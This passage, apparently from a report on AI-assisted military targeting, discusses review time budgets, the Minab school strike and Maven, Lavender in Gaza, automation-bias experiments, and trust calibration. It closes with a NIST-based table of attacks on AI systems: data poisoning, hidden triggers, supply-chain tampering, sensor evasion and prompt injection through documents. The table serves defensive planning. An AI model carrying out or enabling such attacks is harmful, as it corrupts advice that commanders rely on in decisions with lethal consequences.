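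The most straightforward way to give each target more review time is to add reviewers. Giving 1,000 targets 20 minutes each takes 42 people, and 5,000 targets take 209. The new reviewers will probably be less experienced. If all the reviewers consult the same outdated record, they will all approve the cooperative's yard.

A cap of 480 proposals a day guarantees 20 minutes for each and makes the commander decide which targets matter most. As a result, some real launchers will not be struck. The software's ranking will probably determine which 480 proposals the officers see, so the cap gives that ranking more influence. The cap also does not filter out mistaken records that rank near the top.

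Review by risk gives the most time to the targets where a mistake would do the most harm. The staff might give 200 risky targets 36 minutes each and the other 800 only 3 minutes each, which uses all 9,600 minutes. This works only if the targets are sorted correctly. If the software sorts by its own records, which list the cooperative's yard as a military depot away from any homes, the yard gets 3 minutes. The staff can reduce this danger by sorting with outside data, such as a public map, and by giving some low-risk targets a full check at random. Moving 40 of the 800 into the slower queue cuts each full check from 36 minutes to about 30, a modest loss for finding out whether the sorting works.

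The last option is to approve a class of targets in advance. Suppose five officers spend a day deciding that the coalition may strike any Arden launcher of a particular model outside the towns. The other 15 have 7,200 minutes to confirm that each of 5,000 detections is such a launcher, or 1.4 minutes per detection. By approving the class, the officers have decided that launchers are worth striking, but the software's mistakes are mostly about whether a given vehicle is a launcher. If nobody checked each target, a drone sent against the class would be an autonomous weapon. Class approval makes more sense against incoming missiles, which an air defence crew can identify fairly well by speed and path.

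The best arrangement for the Belmar campaign is probably to review cases by risk, use outside data to sort them, and cap the queue at what the staff can handle. More reviewers would allow a higher cap. Class approval could work for defending the ports against missiles, but not for strikes in Arden.

### Maven's part in the war with Iran

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is the largest known test of review at this pace. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Several sources told CNN that language models such as Claude, whose maker Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use, also sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when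 using AI*).

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the best account of how this changed the staff's work, citing anonymous officials who took part in a later Pentagon investigation. In past conflicts, staffs had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and judge how each target served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes.

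The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Both statements are consistent with the officials' account, so the important question is how closely the people with final authority looked at what they approved.

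The rate of strikes gives only a rough idea of how long reviewers spent on each one. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, calculates that the widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This assumes that one person made every decision, one after another, all on the first day. But staffs work in parallel, and they had begun choosing these targets before the war started. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, the same 1,000 strikes would allow nearly 29 minutes each. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers or the time they spent, so the pace alone can't show that review was superficial.

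Accuracy figures are also scarce. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts Maven's success at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent. At that rate, reviewers who received every label would have to correct about 400 in each 1,000. But the best-documented mistake of the war began with an old database entry, not an error in recognising an object in an image.

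### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reports disagree on how many people died. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while the local prosecutor reported 156 (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reported at least 165 deaths, and Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 (The Independent, 2026, *Old intelligence and AI?*). CNN cited Iranian state media for at least 168 dead children, but that figure may include adults because it is so close to other reports' totals. The UN count looks the most reliable because investigators made it independently and it almost matches the prosecutor's.

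The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to the Los Angeles Times, satellite images show new walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which feeds targeting. The site therefore entered Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and was among the targets recommended for the first day. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both the main database and its delayed replacement. It did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

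According to the officials, most of the conditions for effective review were missing. The administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left little time to finalise targets. But the building had been there for years, so somebody could have checked it much earlier. Commercial satellite images and the analyst's note contained the evidence that would have stopped the strike, but it was missing from the record that the reviewers used.

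The officials also say that some Central Command staff mistakenly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but they could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir says that the data in Maven, and the job of spotting faulty intelligence, are other people's responsibility, and that nothing points to a failure of its software. If both accounts are right, some staff relied on a check that nobody was making.

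Hegseth had cut several of the Pentagon's civilian harm units by roughly 90 percent, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders decided not to involve them. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were never compulsory. The officials say it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. They do not say whether any reviewer hesitated or felt unable to refuse.

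Accounts of AI's role vary widely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. ABNA24's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand saw "no reason to believe" AI had any involvement in targeting in the war, though she wanted proof. Her statement is hard to reconcile with what US officials have said about Maven.

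EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the school site. The fuller account says only that the site went into Maven and emerged as a recommended target, so an algorithm may have ranked it highly or staff may have picked it while using the software. David Petraeus, the retired general, believes that a person made the final decision.

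The evidence indicates that the misclassification predated the AI-assisted planning. Software helped carry it through planning much faster than before, and some staff trusted the software to catch exactly this kind of problem. Nothing public shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. The officials mostly describe people relying on software to do something it did not do, so it is not useful to ask whether people or AI were to blame.

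The UN mission found that the United States was reckless, not just negligent, in failing to verify the target, a finding that depends on the legal duty to verify targets. Some uncertainty also remains about the intelligence. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* reports that the mission also said US forces relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, while the Pentagon officials stress the outdated database record. Both accounts may be true, but they point to different missed checks, one on the age of the record and the other on the report of the commander's whereabouts.

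The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted an initial version in April and Central Command has held it since. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest.

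The remedies in the Belmar example would have had mixed results here. More reviewers reading the same database would have seen the same classification. A cap on proposals would not have removed a site that planners wanted to hit on the first day, and advance approval of Revolutionary Guard facilities would have covered the school too. Sorting by risk might have worked, but only with a map or image from outside the database. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but judging how well they work also requires an estimate of how many errors they missed.

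### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Press reports from Gaza describe a much more cursory review. According to Roth's opinion piece *AI weapons systems are already here*, Lavender, an Israeli system, looked for patterns in phone use that it equated with membership of Hamas. Intelligence officers approved the names and passed them on for attack. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

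The claims come from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They also said that the army knew from a sample check that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that reviewers often confirmed only that the target was a man. If that error rate held across the whole list, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 people by mistake.

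A second system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his forces used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. The best-known reports on Gospel focus on this speed and give no error rate or review time comparable to those for Lavender.

The Israeli military rejects the central claims. It says it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces may attack, and says analysts must examine each target independently. The military has acknowledged using Gospel, which it says gives recommendations to human analysts.

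The testimony is specific, but it is anonymous and outsiders cannot check it against the army's logs. The denial mostly concerns what the software is for and what the rules require. Analysts could have been required to examine each target independently and still have spent only 20 seconds on each one. Timestamps from the review system would show how long they spent, but the military has not released any.

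If the quoted officer's account is accurate, lack of time doesn't fully explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each target. He said he handled dozens of targets a day, and 48 targets at that rate take only 16 minutes, though he may have had many other duties. Roth's explanation is that the demand for targets took precedence over review. If so, adding reviewers would have changed little unless they also had evidence to check and commanders who wanted them to use it.

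### Redesigning review, or slowing the strikes

The War on the Rocks essay accepts that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight and also get the full speed of AI targeting. It concludes that they should redesign oversight using AI. Software could find relevant precedents or warn that a strike might offend a coalition partner. It could also act as a permanent "red team" (a group whose job is to challenge a plan), testing every recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The essay expects this to require more trust in the technology than governments are comfortable with now.

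It also concedes several difficulties. Questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time the software saved. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which later experiments in this field have measured. And when nobody can follow how a system chose a target, investigators can't learn from its mistakes. By contrast, after a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed.

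Hehir's argument supports slowing down. She writes that the faster these connected systems run, the harder it is for people to detect errors and correct course. A false assessment could lead to a targeting recommendation that is approved within seconds. Describing the Pentagon's approach, Gary Corn, a former senior legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas, "We're going to sprint as fast as we can with scissors". By Hehir's reasoning, militaries should strike no more targets than people can properly check. The obvious objection is that an opponent may not accept the same limit and could act faster.

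The disagreement depends largely on whether an AI checker makes the same mistakes as the people and software it checks. Suppose officers miss 40 of every 100 bad proposals, and a checker catches 60 percent of all bad proposals. If its mistakes are unrelated to the officers', it finds 24 of those 40, and 16 get through. If it relies on the same faulty record as the officers, it may find none of the 40. A checker that read only the main military database would have confirmed that the Minab school was a Revolutionary Guard site, while one that examined recent satellite images might have flagged the playground.

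Some judgments will take human time even with a perfect checker. The essay describes a hypothetical strike on an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also quietly exploring a ceasefire. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether forces could strike and a policy adviser on whether they should, and the essay argues that no algorithm can settle the second question. If 50 of the Belmar headquarters' 1,000 daily targets raise an issue like this and each takes an hour, they use 3,000 of the 9,600 minutes, leaving about 7 minutes for each of the other 950.

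The case for researching a redesign is convincing, but it does not justify speeding up operations before anyone has measured the new checks. A command should show that its checker works from separate data and catches errors that officers miss before it raises the number of strikes. Until then, slowing down does little harm to operations where the targets are buildings. Even if a commander wants to strike hundreds of them at once for surprise, staff can check them in the weeks before and leave out any they have not checked.

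### What an auditor could measure

An auditor can start with the refusal rate, the share of proposals that reviewers turn down. A low rate may mean that the software is good or that reviewers aren't checking carefully, so the auditor needs to compare it with the software's error rate. Suppose trials suggest that 5 percent of proposals are wrong. Among 1,000 proposals, about 50 would be bad. If reviewers refused only 5, about 45 bad proposals went through even if every refusal was correct. This estimate relies on the trial results, which enemy deception can make outdated.

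Average review time can hide large differences between cases. The 9.6 minutes in the time budget could mean that every target got 9.6 minutes, or that 900 got 1 minute and 100 got 87. The uneven split may reflect sensible review by risk, or officers may have approved most targets with little scrutiny and argued over a few. The auditor should check what kinds of target got the shortest reviews. Recording what the officer opened during each review also helps, because a case can stay on the screen for ten minutes while the officer is on the telephone about another one.

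The most direct measure is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The auditor adds proposals known to be wrong to the normal queue, without telling the reviewers which they are, and counts how many they refuse. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. If a headquarters plants 50 errors and its reviewers refuse 40, they have caught 80 percent, and their true catch rate probably lies between about 67 and 89 percent. With only 10 planted errors and 8 refusals, the range is roughly 49 to 94 percent, which is too wide for the auditor to tell a good review from a bad one.

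The planted cases should include different kinds of mistake. Reviewers who always notice a mislabelled vehicle may never notice an outdated record, so some cases should resemble Minab, with a high-confidence classification, an old date and contrary evidence available only outside the system. The auditor also has to count how many sound proposals the reviewers refuse, since an officer who refused everything would catch every planted error. Each planted case needs a technical lock that prevents it from reaching a weapon, because a reviewer who misses the error will approve the strike.

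## Matching trust to how reliable the system is

A reviewer who can spot most errors will still miss many if they trust the software enough to skip checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Belmar headquarters' software proposes 1,000 targets, that 100 of them are wrong, and that a careful check catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. A reviewer who checks every proposal lets 20 wrong targets through. A second reviewer, equally skilled and using the same software, trusts it enough to check only a quarter of the proposals, chosen at random. This reviewer checks about 25 of the wrong targets and catches about 20, so about 80 get through. The roughly 60 extra mistakes come entirely from the second reviewer's greater trust in the software.

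Distrust does harm too. An officer who refuses half of the proposals without reading them still lets about 50 bad ones through and rejects about 450 of the 900 good ones.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust here is a person's willingness to rely on a system that might fail. Trustworthiness is how reliably the system does its task under stated conditions. Either can change without the other. For example, a software update may make a tool less reliable while staff keep relying on it as before. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness.

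To do this, a reviewer needs to know the conditions in which the software makes more errors, as well as its average error rate. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 proposals come from images taken at dusk and that 70 of those are wrong, compared with 30 of the other 750. The software is right 90 percent of the time overall, 72 percent of the time on dusk images and 96 percent of the time on the rest. A reviewer who has time for 250 checks and uses them all on the dusk images catches 56 bad proposals and lets 44 through, whereas the same number of random checks let 80 through.

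How much an officer should rely on a system also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a proposal has a chance *e* of being wrong, and a mistake does *h* times as much harm as the delay from a check. If checks catch 80 percent of errors, a check is worthwhile when 0.8 × *e* × *h* is greater than 1. If *h* is 50 for a strike, an officer should check whenever *e* is above 2.5 percent, as it is for the daylight images. If *h* is 5 for a supply route, the threshold is 25 percent. An officer who believes two tools are equally reliable may therefore be right to check only one of them.

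Some scholars think "trust" is the wrong word to use about a machine, because trusting someone normally involves a view of that person's motives and the possibility of betrayal. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a Royal United Services Institute paper, keeps the word but defines trusting an AI system as having certain expectations of how it will behave, without reference to motives.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, thinks this kind of definition leaves out too much. He draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's words for trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. He points out that a targeting system could reliably find enemy vehicles and never take account of the civilians beside them. A commander can deal with much of this problem by defining the task properly. A tool that is right 96 percent of the time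 at finding launchers may do far worse at finding launchers that the coalition can lawfully strike, and officers should decide how far to rely on it from the second figure.

### Good and bad grounds for trust

People also trust for reasons unrelated to error rates. In *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, a Marine captain's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Thompson (2021) sorts these reasons into rational, affective and normative ones, using a scheme from a 2020 article by Ryan. He gives the example of a quarterback in American football who relies on his linemen to block. The quarterback's trust is rational because he knows they are strong enough and have practised, affective because he believes they want to keep him from getting hurt, and normative because a teammate who didn't block would betray the team.

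Only rational trust in software is justified. Software has no goodwill or sense of obligation towards its user, so neither can be a reason to expect good results from it. Users still respond to a friendly manner. Thompson explains this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of intuitive judgment, in which people who cannot answer a hard question unconsciously answer an easier one instead. An officer at the Belmar headquarters who has no figures for the software's performance at dusk may go by the admiral's endorsement or by how attentive and helpful the software seems, which will not change when its data becomes unreliable.

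Thompson then pairs the system's actual state with the user's opinion of it, which gives four combinations. The consequences below come from applying those combinations to a campaign headquarters.

| | The user trusts the system | The user distrusts the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system is sound | Justified trust: the staff gain the speed they wanted | Unjustified mistrust: the staff recheck everything, or return to slower manual work |
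| The system is compromised | Unjustified trust: the staff build plans on outputs that may fail without warning | Justified mistrust: the staff hold back and look for the fault |

He counts bad design as a form of compromise, along with deliberate attack. He devised the grid for planners who want to mislead an enemy's users, but a headquarters can also use it to examine its own users. Its main weakness is that it treats both trust and soundness as all-or-nothing. The software in the dusk example deserves a good deal of trust at noon and much less six hours later, so an officer who trusts it the same amount all day moves from one box to another.

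Justified and unjustified trust feel the same to the officer, who can tell them apart only with evidence about the system's performance. Thompson says the user needs to know what task the system was built for, how well it does that task, and enough about how it works to monitor both. He acknowledges that no experiment has tested his central claim that affective and normative cues can shift users' trust independently of the system's quality. He adds that few of the studies he relies on used military personnel.

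### What experiments have measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject with a military task. In it, 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, decided whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

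People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People also changed their answers more often when the image was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice. These figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on AI and are only indirect evidence of automation bias.

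In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated good changes of answer from bad ones. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of the trials with AI advice, compared with 9 percent for civilians. After adjusting for skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent.

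The cadets did no better at accepting good advice. The paper reports that they rejected correct AI recommendations in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians did so in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the cadets' total seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. That total, 516 trials, is close to the number expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions is about 524). The paper also acknowledges that the measure cannot fully separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

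The result on wrong advice is encouraging, but the experiment had several limits. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course credit, and no lives depended on the answers. The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, acting on bad advice, and not the other, failing to act when the software gives no advice. Failing to act may matter more in a campaign headquarters, because officers never see the targets that a ranking leaves out.

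Evidence from serving officers is mostly about their attitudes. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Navy war colleges, the group from which future generals and admirals will come. In the first of two studies, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), each officer read about an AI system and rated their trust in it and support for it from one to five. The system was either tactical or strategic and had either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a version that specified neither the level of use nor the type of oversight.

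Compared with that baseline, trust in strategic AI was 18.8 percent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 percent lower under human oversight. Officers gave the most support to tactical AI under machine oversight, and they supported it more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare that goes against their preferences. The sample does not represent the US military as a whole, and he does not claim it does.

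His second study was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary systems that differ in several features at once so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. He varied nine features, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that officers trusted AI more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, remained under some human control and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. He takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically, and cites a 2025 study which found that senior British officers used largely similar criteria.

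The survey cannot show that these officers' trust is calibrated, even though they sound discerning. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology based on the perception that it will perform reliably, and notes that some scholars call this "calibrated trust". But a perception is calibrated only if it matches the system's actual performance, and the systems in the survey were imaginary, so they had no performance to match. International oversight, for example, might reassure an officer without making the software more accurate, although inspectors might also find faults that its developers had missed.

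### Two Patriot accidents and an airliner

Trained crews have relied too much on automation in war. In 2003 two accidents involving the Patriot air defence system killed three people. Faults in its automated tracking and its "identification friend or foe" equipment, which is supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, contributed to the accidents. Horowitz and Kahn, who cite a 2004 Ministry of Defence report among their sources, describe a chain of simultaneous human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Established practice made matters worse because it favoured the automated settings.

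That last detail changes the remedy, because if standing procedures tell a crew to rely on the automatic settings, the crew may over-rely on the machine without any personal bias towards it. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction, and blame the senior people responsible for procedures that demand more trust than a system's accuracy warrants. A headquarters could staff its review cell entirely with officers as sceptical as the West Point cadets and still approve bad strikes if its rules treated the software's answer as correct until somebody proved it wrong. Balis and O'Neill argue more broadly that users need to trust an AI system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, but that trust at the level of the organisation is the hardest to achieve and arguably the most important.

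Trusting a system too little can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An order to trust the machine less might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would not have prevented this one, so crews need a way to tell when the system is reliable.

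### Ways to calibrate trust

The most direct approach is to train people on the system's known failures. Wood recommends that a system's future users take part while developers are still training it, see the data it learns from and the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it themselves. At Belmar, officers might spend a day feeding the image model pictures of milk tankers taken at different hours until they knew when it started misclassifying them as launchers.

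The West Point results are consistent with this approach but do not prove that it works. Cadets, who study AI and military decision-making, resisted bad advice better than civilians did, but the two groups also differ in many other ways, and the study does not establish the cause. The nine-country survey suggests a risk, since reliance on AI was highest among people who knew a moderate amount about it. The survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that a short course would make anyone more credulous, but it is a good reason to test officers after such a course instead of assuming that it helped. Training on known failures also does not address unknown ones, including those that an enemy creates on purpose.

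A second approach is for the software to give a confidence level with each proposal, which an auditor can then check. Of 200 proposals marked as 90 percent certain, about 20 should be wrong. If the auditor finds 50 wrong, "90 percent" means 75 percent in practice, and officers should read it that way until the developers correct it.

Both aircraft experiments tested a verbal equivalent of such numbers rather than the numbers themselves. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6 percent of the time when it was still in testing. Comparable civilians showed almost no difference. The researchers see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it would be sensible in ordinary life. But they decided at random whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as better tested was no more accurate,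 and the cadets were responding to a reassuring description. A certainty score can also mislead when it measures the wrong thing. A model may give a 99 percent probability that a photograph shows a military building but have no information about who has moved in since.

Explanations may help users judge how far to trust an AI system, and Thompson holds that rational trust begins with some insight into how the system works. Wood is more doubtful, noting that a system with explanations can be as hard to understand as one without, that users have to trust the explanation as well as the answer, and that a plausible explanation may create a false sense of security. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much mental effort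 can make misplaced trust more likely.

An explanation is more useful when it contains specific claims that an officer can check. "This vehicle matches the profile of a launcher" gives the officer nothing to check, whereas "This vehicle is 12 metres long, and a radio intercept at 14:10 placed a launcher on this road" gives two claims to compare with the original image and intercept. The comparison helps only if the officer can reach those originals without going through the same software.

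Track records by condition have the strongest rationale because they show performance directly. In the dusk example, knowing where the errors occurred reduced the number of bad proposals that got through from 80 to 44 with no extra work. But records often include little data on the conditions that matter. If the software made one mistake in 20 dusk images during trials, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 25 percent. A record also applies only to one version of the software facing one kind of enemy, and either may change during a campaign.

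A good record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade halves the number of wrong targets in the Belmar example from 100 to 50. If reviewers see so few errors that they catch only 40 percent of them instead of 80, 30 wrong targets get through instead of 20, a worse result despite the better software. Planting known errors in the queue might help, since reviewers would see mistakes more often than the software makes them.

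### The handler and the dog

Wood combines several of these methods in a single model. He proposes that people work with opaque AI systems the way handlers work with military dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind and does not need to. Through long training together, the handler learns what the dog does well, what upsets it and when it is about to misbehave, and uses that knowledge to decide when to let it off the leash. Wood thinks this familiarity is a better basis for trust than technical transparency. He would have the same handlers help train the system, deploy it, and investigate and repair it after a mistake. They would also have to halt a strike if they judged the system unsafe to use.

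He offers the model as a philosophical argument and a sketch, and has not tested it on military teams. It is attractive because it makes a named person responsible for knowing the system's weaknesses, and rules out handing a finished product to a staff that has never seen it fail. It also gives a reason to listen to an experienced operator who says something is wrong but cannot yet explain what.

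Wood himself notes several differences between dogs and software. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, whereas a fault in networked software can spread to many platforms at once. Dogs misbehave out of fear or excitement, while software fails because of programming errors, bad data or enemy interference, so the warning signs are different. Handlers can also become too attached. He cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, and of a soldier who brought a wrecked robot in for repair with tears in his eyes.

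Wood and Thompson also conflict over attachment. Wood wants handlers to see the AI as a teammate, whether or not it is one, because he thinks this will make them more alert to its independence. In Thompson's scheme, feelings of fellowship are affective grounds for trust, which can keep trust high after performance has dropped. Both effects are plausible. An experiment could compare them by introducing the same software to some officers as a tool and to others as a partner, making it perform worse partway through, and recording how soon each group noticed.

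The model is also harder to apply to campaign planning than to a weapon or a robot. A dog handler sees within seconds whether the dog has done the right thing. An officer who accepts an AI plan to land at the southern port first may wait three weeks to learn whether it was a good one, and will never see how the alternative would have gone. Intuition needs prompt feedback to develop, so a handler's intuition about the system is likely to be much better for image recognition or convoy routing than for courses of action. Exercises could supply some of the missing feedback by simulating the same plan many times, but that feedback would be only as accurate as the simulation.

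### Who decides what counts as trustworthy

Before a headquarters can match its trust to a system's trustworthiness, someone has to decide how to measure trustworthiness. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, describes a contest inside the Pentagon over that decision. Engineers would define trustworthy AI by technical assurance, such as resistance to data tampering and good results in laboratory tests. Lawyers and compliance officials would look for explanations, a human in the loop and compatibility with allies' systems. The troops who use a system would ask whether it is reliable, easy to use and able to withstand battlefield conditions.

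Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official who now works for an advocacy group, wants the troops' definition to prevail. He expects the engineers' version to produce systems that are secure but brittle, or that never reach the field, and he thinks the lawyers' version does more to settle who takes the blame than to win wars. He would have the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer arbitrate between the three. He also wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before any AI system enters production, and to give units the money and authority to test systems in the field.

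His best argument is that operators know about conditions that laboratory tests leave out. The Air Force's DASH 3 simulation, for instance, could not fully model weather. He proposes asking whether a system works with poor communications, reduces its users' mental load, fits in with other command-post software without expert help, and fails gracefully. These are good questions, and most of them concern measurable performance.

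But Plummer also says that the operators' definition measures trustworthiness by adoption. This confuses how much people trust a system with how reliable it is, which are the two things calibration is supposed to compare. Adoption is not even a dependable sign of trust, since the officers in Lushenko's first survey supported some AI that they did not trust. Trust can also be misplaced. Before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, so measuring their confidence would have made the software look more trustworthy. Operators are also unlikely to notice altered training data if the system behaves normally in every exercise, and detecting it takes engineers. Lawyers can help by asking who last verified a target and when, which was the most important question at Minab.

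Letting each group block a system for failings in its own field would be safer, as would testing how operators rely on the system instead of how confident they are in it. Suppose that in an exercise with jammed links and old records, officers receive 100 sound proposals and 100 faulty ones from each of two tools. With the first tool, they accept 90 of the sound proposals and 85 of the faulty ones. With the second, they accept 85 sound and 20 faulty. The first tool has higher adoption, with 175 acceptances to 105, but officers using it can barely tell its good advice from its bad, so the headquarters should choose the second.

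## Checking how an adversary could compromise the system

An exercise with jammed links and old records shows how officers cope with faults that its planners thought of, but Arden will look for others. A staff can prepare for those only if it knows which parts of the system Arden could reach and what Arden could do there.

The terms used to describe how an adversary could compromise an AI system usually come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI.

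### Sorting attacks by aim and access

The taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as an image model that labels vehicles, from generative AI, such as a language model that drafts plans. It then classifies each attack by when it happens, what the attacker wants, what they can control and how much they know about the system.

An attacker may want to make the system slow or useless (an attack on availability), make it produce outputs that suit the attacker (integrity), or extract information from it (privacy). With generative AI, an attacker may also want to bypass the owner's limits on the model's use. Arden would probably gain most from an attack on integrity, because a headquarters notices an outage and turns to paper maps, but may go on acting on a false picture. An attack on privacy leaves the outputs correct but could still reveal to Arden which of its launchers are on the target list.

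Access is the most useful of these categories for a staff because they can find out who has access but can only guess at Arden's aims and knowledge. An attacker might control some of the training data, the model, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or might only be able to send it questions and read the answers. NIST leaves ordinary hacking, such as breaking into the network, to other guides, but a headquarters has to include it because a false symbol on the commander's screen does the same harm however it got there.

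The table follows a targeting and planning system from its training data to that screen.

| Stage | What an adversary could do | Access needed | Visible signs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add or alter examples (poisoning) | Influence over some of the sources that developers collect from | Lower accuracy if the aim is disruption, often none if the aim is a few chosen cases | Wrong answers, either in general or only in those cases |
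| Model | Plant a hidden trigger | The training data, the training software or the model file | None until the trigger appears | Normal behaviour, then failure when the adversary chooses |
| Suppliers and updates | Pass on a tampered model, dataset or software component | A position inside a supplier, or control of its deliveries | A file that differs from what the supplier sent, or none if the supplier's own copy is bad | Any of the above, wherever staff install the update |
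| Live sensor inputs | Disguise real objects or display false ones (evasion and decoys) | Physical control of what the sensors see | Labels that disagree with what a person sees in the image | Missed, false or misidentified targets |
| Documents | Hide instructions in text that a language model reads (prompt injection) | The ability to get a document in front of the model | Summaries that leave out or contradict their sources, or unexpected actions by an agent | False advice, leaked data or unauthorised actions |
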